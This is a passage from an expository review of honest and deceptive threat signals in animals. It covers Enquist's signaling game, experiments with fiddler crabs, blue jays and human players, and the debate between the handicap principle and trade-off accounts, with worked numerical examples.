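Two hermit crabs may never meet again, whereas monkeys in the same group threaten each other repeatedly and can remember the outcomes. Laidre (2005), in *Honest signaling of intentions*, used mandrills, large African monkeys that live in groups, to compare two explanations of why threats are honest. One is that threatening exposes the sender to attack. The other is that the animals recognize each other and remember how earlier disputes ended.

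Laidre ranked the mandrills by which of them moved away when another approached, then recorded how they responded to each other's threats. The mandrills mostly ignored threats from subordinates. Threats from dominants produced the desired response more often, but still less than half the time. When a subordinate did not yield, the dominant was significantly more likely to direct further aggression at it.

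That pattern fits the second explanation. A dominant mandrill that let a subordinate ignore its threat might find its next threat ignored too, so following up may be worthwhile even when the immediate prize alone wouldn't justify it. Suppose the dominant loses 1 by following up and wins a prize worth only 0.5, but raises the chance that the subordinate will yield from 30% to 50% in each of their next ten disputes over similar prizes. Those later gains total 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the dominant ends up 0.5 ahead.

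However, the results don't show that subordinates' threats were bluffs. Other mandrills may have ignored them because they already knew the subordinate would lose, no matter how determined it was. A dominant mandrill also probably risks little by attacking a subordinate, so following through on a threat is a weaker test of honesty than it would be between equals.

Laidre found almost no retaliation against threats, which counts against the first explanation. But retaliation could deter threats without being common. If mandrills avoid threatening any animal that would hit back, an observer will see few retaliatory attacks. Laidre also found that riskier threats were more effective and that mandrills were less likely to use the riskiest ones against animals that ranked above them, which gives this idea some support. Laidre suggests that this kind of risk matters mainly when an animal moves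 to a new group and faces unfamiliar opponents, or when two animals are changing places in the hierarchy and their past disputes are no longer a good guide.

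## Models in which cheap threats are honest

Unlike mandrills in a group, strangers have no past disputes by which to judge a threat. If a threat takes almost no effort and the two animals will never meet again, the receiver needs some other reason to believe it. Maynard Smith thought no such reason could exist, because animals with little will to fight would copy any display that worked until it meant nothing. In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist published a model in which copying brings no advantage. van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon (2011), in *Signaling Aggression*, call it the first rigorous model to show that reliable aggressive signals can be evolutionarily stable.

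In Enquist's model, signaling does not itself reduce an animal's fitness. The signals stay honest because a weak animal that signals strength will sometimes face a strong opponent and risk injury in a fight.

### Enquist's game

1. Two animals want the same prize. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not its rival's.
2. Both give one of two displays, A or B, at the same time. Neither display takes any effort, and any animal can give either.
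3. Each animal sees the other's display, then attacks at once, flees, or waits. An animal that waits lets its rival leave and attacks only if it stays.

A strong animal always beats a weak one, and equal opponents each win half the time. In the honest strategy Enquist tested, a strong animal shows A. It attacks at once if its rival also shows A, and waits if its rival shows B. A weak animal shows B, flees from a rival that shows A, and fights one that shows B.

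If every animal follows this strategy, only equals fight. Let V be the value of the prize, C the expected harm from a fight between equals, and D the harm to a weak animal when a strong one attacks it. With V = 10, C = 3 and D = 20, the payoffs in such a population are:

| | Meets a strong rival | Meets a weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak, honest (shows B)** | 0 | V/2 − C = 2 |
| **Weak, bluffing (shows A)** | −D = −20 | V = 10 |
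| **Strong, honest (shows A)** | V/2 − C = 2 | V = 10 |

Against a weak rival, a bluffer does 8 better than an honest weak animal because it gets the whole prize without a fight. Against a strong rival it does 20 worse. In symbols, the gain is V/2 + C and the loss is D. If a share q of the animals are strong, a weak animal does best to be honest when

qD > (1 − q)(V/2 + C).

With these payoffs, bluffing does worse than honesty when 20q > 8(1 − q), so q, the proportion of strong animals, must be above about 0.29. If 20% of animals are strong, a bluffer averages 4 and an honest weak animal 1.6, so bluffing spreads. If half are strong, the bluffer averages −5 and the honest weak animal 1, so bluffing does not spread.

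Enquist assumed equal numbers of strong and weak animals, which reduces the condition to D > V/2 + C. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble gives Enquist's condition in the equivalent form V/2 − C > V − D.

Other departures from the strategy also fail. A weak animal that didn't retreat from a rival showing A would always face a strong opponent. A strong animal that showed B would have to fight weak rivals that would have retreated from A, and even an easy win can hurt it slightly.

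A more valuable prize makes bluffing more tempting without making a strong rival's attack more harmful. If V rises to 30, more than 47% of animals have to be strong for honesty to be the better choice. Free signals should therefore be most reliable in contests over less valuable prizes. Gardner and Morris's model of mantis shrimp predicts the opposite, that bluffing becomes rarer as the cavity becomes more valuable, because a better cavity also tempts intruders to challenge. In Enquist's game, by contrast, weak rivals never challenge because a mistake would harm them too much.

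The deterrent works only if strong animals attack at once when a rival shows A. They do this to protect themselves rather than to keep other animals honest. A rival that shows A is normally about to attack, so an animal that waits may take the first blow. But attacking a rival that would have run anyway wastes effort. If the two losses are about equal, attacking at once is better as long as fewer than half of the rivals showing A are bluffing. Above that proportion, strong animals would do better to wait, and bluffers could leave unharmed.

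Similar reasoning can apply to resolve. According to Noble, Enquist's second model showed that free signals of aggressive intent can also be stable. Suppose two equally strong animals meet over food worth 10 to a hungry animal and 2 to a well-fed one, and a hungry animal's attack does harm equal to 3 on the same scale. A well-fed animal that pretends to be hungry gains at most 2 when its rival is also well fed, and loses 3 when its rival is hungry. If half of its rivals are hungry, it does better to leave the food alone. The signal stays honest because the food is worth little to a well-fed animal, even when neither animal is weaker than the other.

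### Why can't the bluffer just run?

In the table, a bluffer loses 20 every time it meets a strong rival. But the bluffer sees its rival's display too, so it could presumably leave as soon as it saw an A. If it always got away unhurt, it would lose nothing by bluffing, the honesty condition could never hold, and every weak animal would bluff. Számadó says explicitly that Enquist's result holds only as long as cheaters cannot flee from a strong animal's attack.

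Threats can stay honest even if bluffers aren't caught every time. With equal numbers of strong and weak animals, a bluffer's average loss from meeting a strong rival has to exceed 8. If a bluffer loses 20 when caught, the strong rival must catch it more than 40% of the time. If only 30% of animals are strong, the rival must catch it more than 93% of the time.

One reason a bluffer might not escape is timing. An honest weak animal can leave safely because a strong rival sees it show B and waits. A strong rival doesn't wait when a bluffer shows A, so the attack has begun by the time the bluffer sees that its rival is also showing A.

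Peter Hurd relied on this in a 1997 extension of Enquist's model. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* assumes that an animal that flees from an attack suffers as much as one that stays to fight. That is plausible for birds squabbling over a few seeds at a feeder, where a single peck lands almost instantly and can do more harm than the food is worth. It is less plausible when the prize is large. Hurd expects such contests to do more harm in total, but over a longer time than an animal needs to make one decision. A bluffer could then leave after the first blow, having suffered only part of D.

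How soon an attack lands also depends on the attacker's distance. *Featured Articles in this Month's Animal Behaviour* (Louise Barrett, 2008) describes a later model by Számadó based on this point. In the model, honest threats are stable up to a certain distance, the "honest striking distance". In a zone beyond it, honest and false threats can coexist. Farther away still, animals should neither threaten nor heed threats.

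In the same example, suppose a strong animal always catches a bluffer at touching distance, and its chance of catching one falls by 10 percentage points with each body length between them. If strong and weak animals are equally common, threats stay honest up to a first boundary of six body lengths, where the chance has fallen to 40%.

The distance at which a threat is credible should differ between species. Giraffes fight standing still, by swinging their heads, so a giraffe can make a credible threat only when it is close enough to hit. An animal that charges and rams can threaten credibly from farther away. Researchers could test this by measuring the distance between two animals when a threat makes one of them leave, and comparing it with how far each species can strike. If threats by ramming species worked only at a giraffe's range, the model would be wrong about why rivals believe them.

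Coming close to threaten carries a vulnerability cost, as the mantis shrimp's exposed posture does. Hurd points out that such a display harms the animal only if its rival attacks. Enquist's display A also does harm only if the rival attacks, but the danger comes entirely from the display's meaning. The game would work just as well if all the animals used B for strength and A for weakness. Stepping forward and stepping back can't trade meanings, because an animal that stepped forward to give in would come within reach of the rival it was trying to avoid.

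Retaliation and vulnerability probably act together, since a strong rival must both want to attack and be close enough to succeed. Van Staaden and colleagues cite animal studies that support retaliation, but describe the evidence for vulnerability costs as contradictory.

Barrett concludes that an animal should believe any rival that presents its weapons ready for use within striking distance. The mantis shrimp's meral spread doesn't qualify, because the animal can't strike from that posture, which may be partly why a soft-shelled resident can use it. Soft residents also usually run when an intruder calls their bluff. If most of them get away, Enquist's condition fails for them, and the model would predict frequent bluffing.

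### Adding a cost changes who should use the signal

In a 1997 model, Hurd confirmed that free signals of strength can be stable whichever of two displays stands for strength, then tested what happens when one display becomes costly to give.

Hurd found that weak animals would use the costly display, whereas the handicap principle predicts that strong ones would. Suppose that half of the animals are strong, and that a strong animal loses 1 by beating a weak rival and now loses 0.7 by showing display A. It then averages 5.3 if it shows A and 5.5 if it shows B, even though its weak rivals stand their ground against B and it has to beat them. Strong animals therefore stop using A.

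The signals are also stable under the opposite convention, in which A indicates weakness. A weak animal that signals honestly loses 0.7 by making the signal and averages 0.3. If it signals strength instead, it avoids that loss but averages −5.

As in the mantis shrimp model, strong animals have the least to gain from avoiding a fight, so the cost of a display deters them first. Hurd notes that the animals would stop using the costly display if they had a third display that was free. The main lesson is that a costly threat does not necessarily come from a strong animal.

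Hurd also extended the free-signal model to any number of grades of strength, each with its own display. More grades make it harder to deter the boldest bluffs. With ten equally common grades, an animal of the weakest grade that gives the top grade's display meets a genuine top-grade rival in only one contest in ten, and its rival leaves in the other nine. With V = 10 and C = 3, honesty is the better choice only if the top-grade rival's attack does harm greater than 88, nearly nine times the value of the prize. Free signals should therefore work better for coarse distinctions than for fine ones, unless an attack by a much stronger animal is likely to kill.

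### Cheating as part of a stable mix

When the honesty condition fails, bluffing spreads but doesn't always replace honest signaling. Számadó showed in 2000 that honest and cheating animals can coexist in Enquist's game, and the example with distances shows how.

At seven body lengths, a strong rival catches a bluffer 30% of the time, so the bluffer loses an average of 6 when it meets one. If no other weak animal bluffs, a bluffer gains 8 against each weak rival, which more than makes up for the loss, so bluffing spreads. Bluffers then start to meet each other. When two meet, both show A and both run, and the usual assumption is that each gets the prize half the time, for an average of 5. An honest weak animal would get nothing against a bluffer, so bluffing gains only 5 in these contests.

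Once two-thirds of weak animals bluff, the average gain against a weak rival is (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 5) = 6, which equals the loss. Bluffing and honesty then do equally well, and bluffing does worse if it becomes any more common. In this population 40% of threats are bluffs, but weak animals still heed threats because the other 60% come from rivals that could seriously harm them.

In this example, honest and cheating animals can coexist only if the average loss from meeting a strong rival is between 5 and 8, which corresponds to distances between six and seven and a half body lengths. At greater distances, all the weak animals bluff, so the display no longer distinguishes strong from weak. This matches the three zones that Barrett describes, though the exact distances depend on invented figures.

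In this mix, some weak animals might always bluff while others never do, or every weak animal might bluff some of the time. A single survey of threats and fights would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to follow individuals over time to tell them apart. Song sparrows that consistently signal too much or too little would fit the first case better, if their over-signaling turns out to be bluffing.

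Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that signals can persist even if they are not honest on average. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model allows this, since more than half of its threats can be bluffs.

### Does the mix evolve?

Even a stable mix of strategies might never evolve. In 2009 Számadó and a co-author simulated the evolution of populations playing a version of Enquist's game. The simulations covered eight strategies and about 10,000 combinations of prize values and costs. Some populations ended up honest, and others with various mixtures of honest animals and cheats.

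Other researchers got very different results. When Hamblin and Hurd started from random or nearly random mixtures of every possible strategy, no signaling evolved. Helgesen and colleagues criticized the 2009 study for its payoffs and its short list of strategies. They found no stable cheating in their own simulations and concluded that there was still no working model of ambiguous threats.

In 2017, Számadó tried to resolve the disagreement by changing these assumptions separately. Each simulated animal had seven genes. One made it strong or weak. Three determined which display it gave when weak and how it then responded to display A and to display B, and the other three determined the same things for when it was strong. Since an animal stayed strong or weak for life, this allowed 36 distinct strategies. All 36 could evolve in every run, but some populations began with a random selection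 of them and others with only the eight from 2009.

The starting population strongly affected the outcome. Populations that began at random usually ended up with no signaling, and honest signaling declined at least as much as cheating. Populations that began with the eight strategies often evolved signaling, and whether it was honest or mixed depended mainly on the prize and the losses from fighting. Letting all 36 strategies evolve made the least difference.

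The payoffs mattered mainly where cheats could coexist with honest animals. In parts of the range where honesty had evolved in the 2009 version, it evolved under either set of payoffs. Where mixes of cheats and honest animals had evolved, Helgesen and colleagues' payoffs made them less common, and nearly eliminated them in one region. The two sets differ most when both animals flee. Helgesen and colleagues let them share the prize without penalty, while the 2009 version also subtracted a penalty for fighting. With the figures used above, that penalty reduces a bluffer's gain from meeting another bluffer from 5 to 2. A mix is then possible whenever the average loss from meeting a strong rival is between 2 and 8, instead of between 5 and 8. Part of the dispute is therefore about what two bluffers do after they scare each other off, which researchers could observe.

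With the prize values and costs that Helgesen and colleagues chose, hardly any signaling evolved under any of the assumptions. Their standard settings were V = 100, C = 15 and D = 50 or 70. If half of the animals are strong, honesty requires D to be above 65, so D = 50 fails Enquist's condition and D = 70 only just meets it. This may help explain why so little signaling evolved, although the share of strong animals could itself evolve in the 2017 simulations.

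In some of Számadó's populations, every animal became strong. The two displays then distinguished animals that would fight from those that would flee, so the displays signaled resolve.

Számadó compares song sparrows to a mix in which both the strong and the weak include honest and dishonest animals. This mix is less robust, since it disappeared under Helgesen and colleagues' payoffs, though a similar mix with a different kind of dishonest weak animal still evolved.

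### How could a convention begin?

Using A to signal strength and fleeing from A are each useful only once the other is common. In a population where displays carry no information about strength, a strong animal gains nothing by showing A because its rivals ignore it, and a rival gains nothing by fleeing from A because weak animals show it as often as strong ones do.

Számadó suggests that signals start as cues, which are informative before any animal uses them to communicate. A dog has to bare its teeth before it can bite, so a rival that backs away from bared teeth avoids some bites. Once rivals back away, a dog can benefit from baring its teeth and stopping there, which would turn the first step of an attack into a display. A threat that began this way would have had its meaning from the start, unlike Enquist's signals A and B, whose meanings are arbitrary.

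Noble tested this idea with simulated animals that could move gradually toward attacking or fleeing and could see their opponent doing the same. Their fighting ability ranged from 5 to 15, and the prize was worth 100. After 5,000 generations, stronger animals made more aggressive opening moves, and weaker ones sometimes copied them. But rivals barely responded to these moves, and the animals fought about as often as a comparison group that couldn't see their opponents' movements. Animals that could see their opponents' strength fought much less.

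The result counts against the idea that useful cues readily turn into signals. However, bluffing in this simulation may have been too safe for Enquist's condition to hold. The strongest opponent did only 15 units of harm per time step, and an animal that advanced once and then turned back could get away after two or three blows. The total harm from those blows is less than half the value of the prize, but Enquist's model requires more than half when strong and weak animals are equally common. A version in which the first blow did most of the damage would be a fairer test.

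Noble also reports a more basic objection from Peter Caryl, who reexamined Enquist's first model in 1987 and argued that it leads to the opposite conclusion, because it leaves out too much of how animals fight.

### Mistakes and longer exchanges

Enquist's model and Hurd's both assume that animals never misread a display. If each animal instead mistook A for B, or B for A, one time in ten, a strong animal could misread an honest weak opponent's B as A and attack, or the weak animal could misread the strong one's A as B and start a fight it can't win. At least one of these errors would happen in 19% of such meetings. With the original figures and equal numbers of strong and weak animals, an honest weak animal's average payoff would fall from 1 to −0.75.

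Bluffing is still much worse, at −4.75. So occasional mistakes needn't make weak animals dishonest, but they could make it better for weak animals to avoid contests altogether, an option the models don't include.

These models also assume that an animal knows how strong it is. Slender crayfish mostly behave as if they don't know their own strength. A weak male that thinks he is strong will show A even without any incentive to bluff, and the threat of retaliation will deter him only if he learns from being beaten.

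Real contests also tend to involve more than one exchange of displays. Leimar and McNamara point out that birds may give long sequences of different threats, that early threats don't always lead to later attacks, and that no model matches these patterns in detail. Some of the repetition may correct mistakes. In Enquist's honest strategy, a strong animal whose rival shows B shows A again before it attacks, which gives a rival that misread the first A a second chance to leave. But if the strong animal also repeated A against a rival showing A, a bluffer would have time to escape, which could make bluffing safe.

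## What limits bluffing: experiments and the dispute over costs

In Enquist's game, a weak animal stays honest because bluffing can get it hurt. If the same danger restrains real animals, they should bluff more where rivals catch fewer bluffers or hurt them less. Some researchers have compared places where the danger differs, and others have run experiments that change the consequences of a false signal.

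### Crowded and sparse crab colonies

Bywater and Wilson compared natural populations of the fiddler crab *G. vomeris*. A male in a crowded colony meets more rivals, so one of them is more likely to test a weak claw. If those rivals are large, failing the test should also do him more harm. Bywater and Wilson therefore used the density of potential opponents to estimate the chance of exposure, and their average size to estimate the harm it would cause. They judged how reliably each male's claw size signaled its strength by comparing the two.

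Claw size was a better guide to strength in populations with a high biomass, where crabs were more numerous and larger. In sparse populations, males grew large but relatively weak claws, according to the University of Queensland's *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012). Bywater's explanation was that these males fight less often and "can get away with it".

The result fits the idea that rivals limit bluffing, but the populations probably differed in other ways. A mudflat with plenty of food can support more and larger crabs, and can also allow each male to grow more claw muscle. Predators may take more claws in some places than in others, which would change how many males have weak, regrown ones. Because density and size were high together, the comparison can't show whether males respond to the chance of being exposed or to the harm that follows.

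Muscle is also more useful to a male that fights often, regardless of how rivals judge his claw. Suppose that growing a full set of claw muscle takes energy worth as much to him as two wins, and raises his chance of winning each fight by 50 percentage points. The muscle is worth growing in a colony where he fights ten times and gains five extra wins on average, but not in one where he fights twice and gains only one. Males in crowded colonies would then have stronger claws even if no crab ever looked at another's claw before fighting.

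Crowding doesn't have the same effect everywhere, since *L. uruguayensis* males in crowded patches seem to have weaker claws. Researchers could settle some of this by having males regrow their claws in crowded and uncrowded enclosures with the same amount of food per crab. If crowded males grew stronger claws, food and predators could not be the reason.

### Blue jays that could lie

Researchers can control the price of a signal much more closely in a laboratory. Polnaszek and Stephens, in *Why not lie*, reported an experiment in which pairs of blue jays played a signaling game for food. Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve*, describe how it worked:

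1. Two jays sat in adjacent cages. Red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state in that trial was "true" or "false".
2. The sender hopped onto one of two perches, which served as its signal.
3. The receiver responded by choosing a perch on the same side as the sender or on the opposite side. It earned food if its choice matched the state.
4. In one version of the game, the sender earned food for the same choice as the receiver did. In the other, the sender did better if the receiver acted as though the state was true, whatever the lights showed.

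Polnaszek and Stephens raised the cost of signaling by making the sender fly back and forth before it could use the perch.

Their model of the game shows when lying should stop. Let a signal of "true" cost the sender c. When the state is true, the sender gets 1 if the receiver responds to the signal and 0 otherwise. When the state is false, it gets a if the receiver falls for a false signal, and b if the receiver responds correctly. A lie therefore gains a − b and costs c, so honesty is better when

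c > a − b.

The cost must also be below 1, or an honest sender would have no reason to signal when the state is true. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, for example, the signal stays honest for any cost between 0.5 and 1. When both birds want the same outcome, a is 0 and b is 1. The gain from lying is then −1, so the sender should be honest even if signaling has no cost.

The jays behaved roughly as predicted. When the interests of sender and receiver agreed, senders were consistently honest, whatever the cost of signaling. When their interests conflicted, senders lied often if the cost was low and much less if it was high. Receivers followed the signals more often when the signals were more reliable. Because the experimenters set the cost themselves, these results are better evidence of causation than the comparison of crab colonies.

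This is less direct evidence about threats, because the flights tired honest senders as much as liars and the receiver had no part in imposing them. A soft mantis shrimp, by contrast, suffers for its display only if an intruder attacks. A closer test would add no burden to signaling itself but would make the sender wait for its next trial whenever the receiver exposed a lie. The experimenters could then vary how often lies were exposed and how long the wait was, which the crab comparison couldn't separate.

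The jays also learned their behavior in the cage, while a wasp's face or a crab's claw evolved over many generations. Számadó and Penn say the method is closer to a "proof of concept" than to a test of how signals evolve.

### People in threat games and soccer matches

Before the jay experiment, Brown (2007) had used people in *Empirical Investigations of Human Behaviour in Game Theoretic Models of Communication* because getting animals to play seemed too difficult. The participants played Enquist's threat game and two versions of a game about signaling aggressiveness. They could see the payoffs throughout, but in Enquist's game they didn't know whether their opponent was strong or weak. Enquist's game is harder than it looks because a player of known strength has 18 possible strategies (two displays, then three responses to each of the opponent's two displays), and a player who may turn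 out to be either strong or weak has 324 (18 × 18).

People didn't play the equilibrium strategies in any of the games. In the simpler games, they scored no worse on average than those strategies would have. In Enquist's game, they scored less than players who all followed the ESS would have, but more than players using a wider set of stable strategies. Brown concluded that people play "competently but not perfectly". Even people who can read the payoffs don't match the predicted figures, so animals that bluff somewhat more or less than a model predicts are weak evidence against it.

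In soccer, where the stakes are real, a player who "dives" falls as though an opponent had tripped him, hoping the referee will award a free kick. In *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, David, Condon and colleagues (2011) analyzed ten televised matches from each of six professional leagues, using slow motion and several camera angles. One observer identified 169 dives and 2,633 falls caused by tackles. Referees awarded a free kick for about a third of the dives and 45% of the tackles, some of which were legal. They punished none of the dives, so the study couldn't test whether punishment deters diving.

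Players dived about twice as often in the zone nearest the opponents' goal as in any of the defensive zones, after adjustment for the size of each zone. This could be because a free kick is worth most there, or because a failed dive near a player's own goal can give the opponents a chance to score. Players also dived more when the score was level, though David and colleagues note that this may partly reflect how much of a match teams spend level.

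The evidence on the chance of being caught is mixed. Referees seemed to recognize dives only in midfield, where they spend most of their time. There they rewarded a smaller share of dives than of tackles. But players dived most near the opponents' goal, even though referees rewarded a smaller share of dives there. This can still make sense if the prize is big enough. If a free kick near goal is worth ten times as much as one in midfield, a dive that works half as often is worth five times as much.

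Referees rewarded a larger share of dives in leagues where dives were more common, and all six leagues ranked in the same order on both measures. David and colleagues had expected the opposite, because referees would grow suspicious where diving was common. Six leagues are thin evidence, but the pattern is consistent with players diving more where referees are easier to fool. Wilson, who worked on both the crab and the soccer studies, told the University of Queensland that individuals cheat more when others are unlikely to detect it. The differences between leagues fit this summary better than the differences between parts of the field. A stronger test would count dives before and after a league introduced fines, and over the same period in similar leagues that did not.

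### Must an honest signal be costly?

All of these studies concern the penalty for bluffing. The best-known explanation of honest signals instead emphasizes the burden of the signal itself. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, traces how the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed this idea, the handicap principle. In 1975 Zahavi argued that a peacock's heavy tail is believable because a weak male carrying one would starve or fall to a predator. A male with a large tail has therefore passed a test. But peacocks' tails vary in size, so two years later Zahavi proposed that each male grows a tail that suits his quality. He also held that signals in general have to be wasteful to be believed.

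Many biologists accepted the idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, a male's chance of surviving is q^a, where q is his quality, between 0 and 1, and a is the size of his signal. His fitness is this chance multiplied by his mating success.

If a strong male has q = 0.7 and a weak one has q = 0.5, one more unit of signal multiplies the strong male's survival by 0.7 and the weak male's by 0.5. If that unit also raises mating success by 60%, the strong male's fitness changes by a factor of 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 and the weak male's by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Only the strong male gains by growing the larger signal, so females can rely on signal size to tell the two apart.

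Grafen took this to show that honest signals must be costly. Critics accept the mathematics but not the conclusion. They point out that a weak male does not exaggerate because a stronger signal would harm him more than it helped, and that this does not depend on how costly either male's current signal is. Peter Hurd, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and others later published models in which signaling has no cost for honest animals and would have one only for liars. Enquist's 1985 game already had this feature.

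A signal can also stay honest when its cost is the same for everyone, provided that its benefits differ. Suppose that loud begging can attract predators, and that this risk amounts to a loss of 3 for any chick. If the food is worth 5 to a hungry chick and 2 to one that has just eaten, only the hungry chick should beg. In the blue jay experiment, too, the flights were the same in both states and only the sender's payoff changed.

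### Costs or trade-offs?

In *A general signalling theory* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2026), Számadó and colleagues argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle altogether and explain honesty by trade-offs. In a trade-off, an animal can't increase one quantity without reducing another. For example, a larger signal might bring a male more mates but shorten his life. Signals stay honest under a conflict of interest, they argue, when the trade-off is worse for an animal that exaggerates than for one that doesn't.

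The change of terms has some practical value. "Cost" can refer to energy, to lost offspring or to the extra loss from signaling more strongly, and Számadó and colleagues show how researchers have slid from one meaning to another. For example, the oxygen measurements on fiddler crab claws show how much energy the muscle uses, but not how many offspring a male loses by growing it, and he may gain offspring if the muscle wins him a burrow. In Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model, the weakest residents threaten because they have the most to gain, which researchers would miss if they looked only at costs.

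Számadó and colleagues say that decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for the handicap principle, and no evidence that costlier signals are more reliable. They also cite a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson altered the tails of male widowbirds, as showing that a long tail is a good investment, not a waste. This experiment is weaker evidence against the handicap principle than they suggest, because even a handicap has to bring in more mates to evolve. Evidence that long tails attract mates doesn't show that they are harmless to survival.

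They make a fairer complaint that the theory of costly signals has mostly ignored dishonesty, although *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* was an early exception. They propose that deception arises when something removes the trade-off that kept a signal honest. An example would be a soft mantis shrimp that can nearly always escape an angry intruder.

Polnaszek and Stephens presented the jay experiment as support for the handicap principle, but Számadó and Penn objected that cost had no effect when the birds' interests agreed, so signals in general don't need it. They also pointed out that the receivers couldn't see the sender's flights, whereas Zahavi thought the waste itself convinced the receiver. And if the experimenters had required flights only for false signals, they argued, honest signals would have had no cost and been just as reliable. In *Why are signals reliable*, Polnaszek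 and Stephens (2015) later argued that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances.

### Changing the two kinds of cost separately

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two explanations against each other with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer secretly labeled a sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two meaningless symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource. The sender earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource, and the receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

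The researchers varied how much more the "high" symbol cost than the "low" one:

| Extra charge for the high symbol | Low-quality sender | High-quality sender | Honest signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| **Same for both** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 56% |
| **Different** | 1,500 | 200 | 71% |

When the charges differed by sender quality, a low-quality sender would pay 1,500 extra to win 1,200, while a high-quality sender would pay only 200 extra. Honesty was highest in this condition, as the trade-off account predicts.

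The experimenters also varied what high-quality senders paid for the high symbol. Some paid 100 forints, some paid nothing, and some received 100. The shares of honest signals were 60%, 57% and 59% respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. When high- and low-quality senders were charged differently, signals were about as honest whether high-quality senders paid for them or made money on them.

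This is good evidence that an honest signal needn't be costly to an honest sender. It is weaker evidence about which kind of cost matters more, because the extra charge varied by up to 1,500 forints, while the price that honest senders paid varied by only 200, a sixth of the prize.

Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the last rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the high symbol and over 90% of low-quality senders used the low one. A receiver that always followed the symbols at that point would have been right about 78% of the time. Receivers lost part of this advantage by handing over the resource after 36% of low symbols across the game.

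### How much of the dispute is about words?

In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues defend a modest version of the handicap idea. They agree that signals stay honest because animals stand to lose by deceiving, and that Zahavi was wrong to make cost a universal principle. But they see costly and cost-free honest signals as results of the same process. If the cost of a signal rises steeply at exactly the point where the signal would become a lie, honest animals bear little or no cost. If it rises gradually, they all bear some cost. The honest animals in Grafen's model bear a cost because of the particular formula he chose for survival.

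They apply the same reasoning to signals that supposedly can't be faked. Stags could in principle evolve longer necks that deepened their roars without making them stronger. They suggest that stags haven't done so because the harm from a longer neck would outweigh the benefit of the deception.

Both sides therefore agree that an experiment on threats should measure what a weak animal would gain and lose by giving a strong animal's signal. They disagree about whether "handicap" is still a useful word and how often honest signaling greatly reduces an animal's fitness in nature. Only fieldwork can settle the second question. Saying that a trade-off keeps a signal honest explains little until someone identifies what a liar gives up, because liars must by definition do worse than honest animals if a signal is stable and honest.

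Maynard Smith and David Harper declined to call a signal costly if only liars suffer for it, partly because receivers' willingness to punish liars needs its own explanation. Fraser replies that harm from punishment is another cost that depends on the receiver, like the risk of injury in a vulnerable posture. The willingness to punish still needs explaining, though for threats the prize itself may be reason enough to test a bluffer.

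### When signals are only partly honest

Much of this dispute is about what makes signals fully honest, but many threats in animal contests are not fully honest. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger published a model in 2013 in which a signal stays useful even though some senders lie. As Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) describes it, senders of the better type always signal, the others sometimes do, and receivers respond to only some signals.

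The begging chicks can illustrate why this mixture persists. Suppose half the chicks are hungry, food is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 4 to a fuller one, and begging now costs only 1. A parent gains 2 by feeding a hungry chick and loses 3 by feeding a fuller one. If parents fed every chick that begged, all the chicks would beg, and parents would lose on average by feeding them. If parents fed none, chicks would gain nothing by begging.

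The system is in equilibrium when two-thirds of the fuller chicks beg and parents feed a quarter of the beggars. A fuller chick that begs then averages 4/4 − 1 = 0, the same as if it stayed quiet, while a hungry one averages 10/4 − 1 = 1.5. Of the chicks that beg, 60% are hungry, so parents neither gain nor lose on average by feeding one (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3). Under the same conditions, begging would have to cost more than 4 to be fully honest.

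Gardner and Morris's model of mantis shrimp has the same structure, with weak residents bluffing some of the time and intruders attacking some displays.

The example also gives a prediction that could distinguish this model from others. If the cost of begging rose from 1 to 2, parents would feed half of the beggars instead of a quarter, but two-thirds of the fuller chicks would still beg. Lying would stop only once the cost passed 4. So if a researcher slightly raised the cost of a signal, receivers should become more trusting before senders become more honest. The jays became more honest as costs rose, but a large enough increase would produce that result in either kind of model.

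Partial honesty also answers two objections to the handicap principle. Careful studies found that begging has little cost for most young birds, which should make it meaningless if cost keeps it honest. And Bergstrom and colleagues showed in 1997 that full honesty can require a signal so costly that both sides would be better off without signaling, which makes it hard to explain how full honesty would evolve. In the 2013 simulations, populations could reach the partly honest state. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* later compared the two outcomes in Maynard Smith's begging game and found that simulated populations were far more likely to become partly honest than to evolve costly, fully honest signals.

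In *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) found that signals between human players also carried some information, even when signaling cost too little to make honesty the best policy.

Evidence from wild animals is harder to get. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes before feeding it. The parents could be showing the partial trust described in the model, or they could be waiting for the fish to digest enough to bring up. Similarly, an animal that ignores one threat from a rival and heeds the next may be responding at random, or it may have noticed something about the rival that the researcher missed.

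### Comparing the animals

To apply these models to a real species, a researcher needs to know how often animals bluff and what each side loses when a rival tests a threat. Few field studies measure either. Webster and colleagues found that research on signal costs, especially recent work, has focused more on what it takes an animal to produce a signal than on how others respond. Dashtbali and colleagues point out that testing a threat may take time and attention as well as risk injury.

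Bywater and colleagues describe the regrown claw of a fiddler crab as one of the clearest cases of an unreliable signal of strength. It is also the only bluff in the table that researchers have counted across wild populations, though they counted males that carry a misleading claw, not threats made with one. In the entries for painted birds and wasps, researchers created the bluffs themselves.

| Animal | What it overstates | How common | What a test costs each side | What seems to limit the bluff |
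|---|---|---|---|---|
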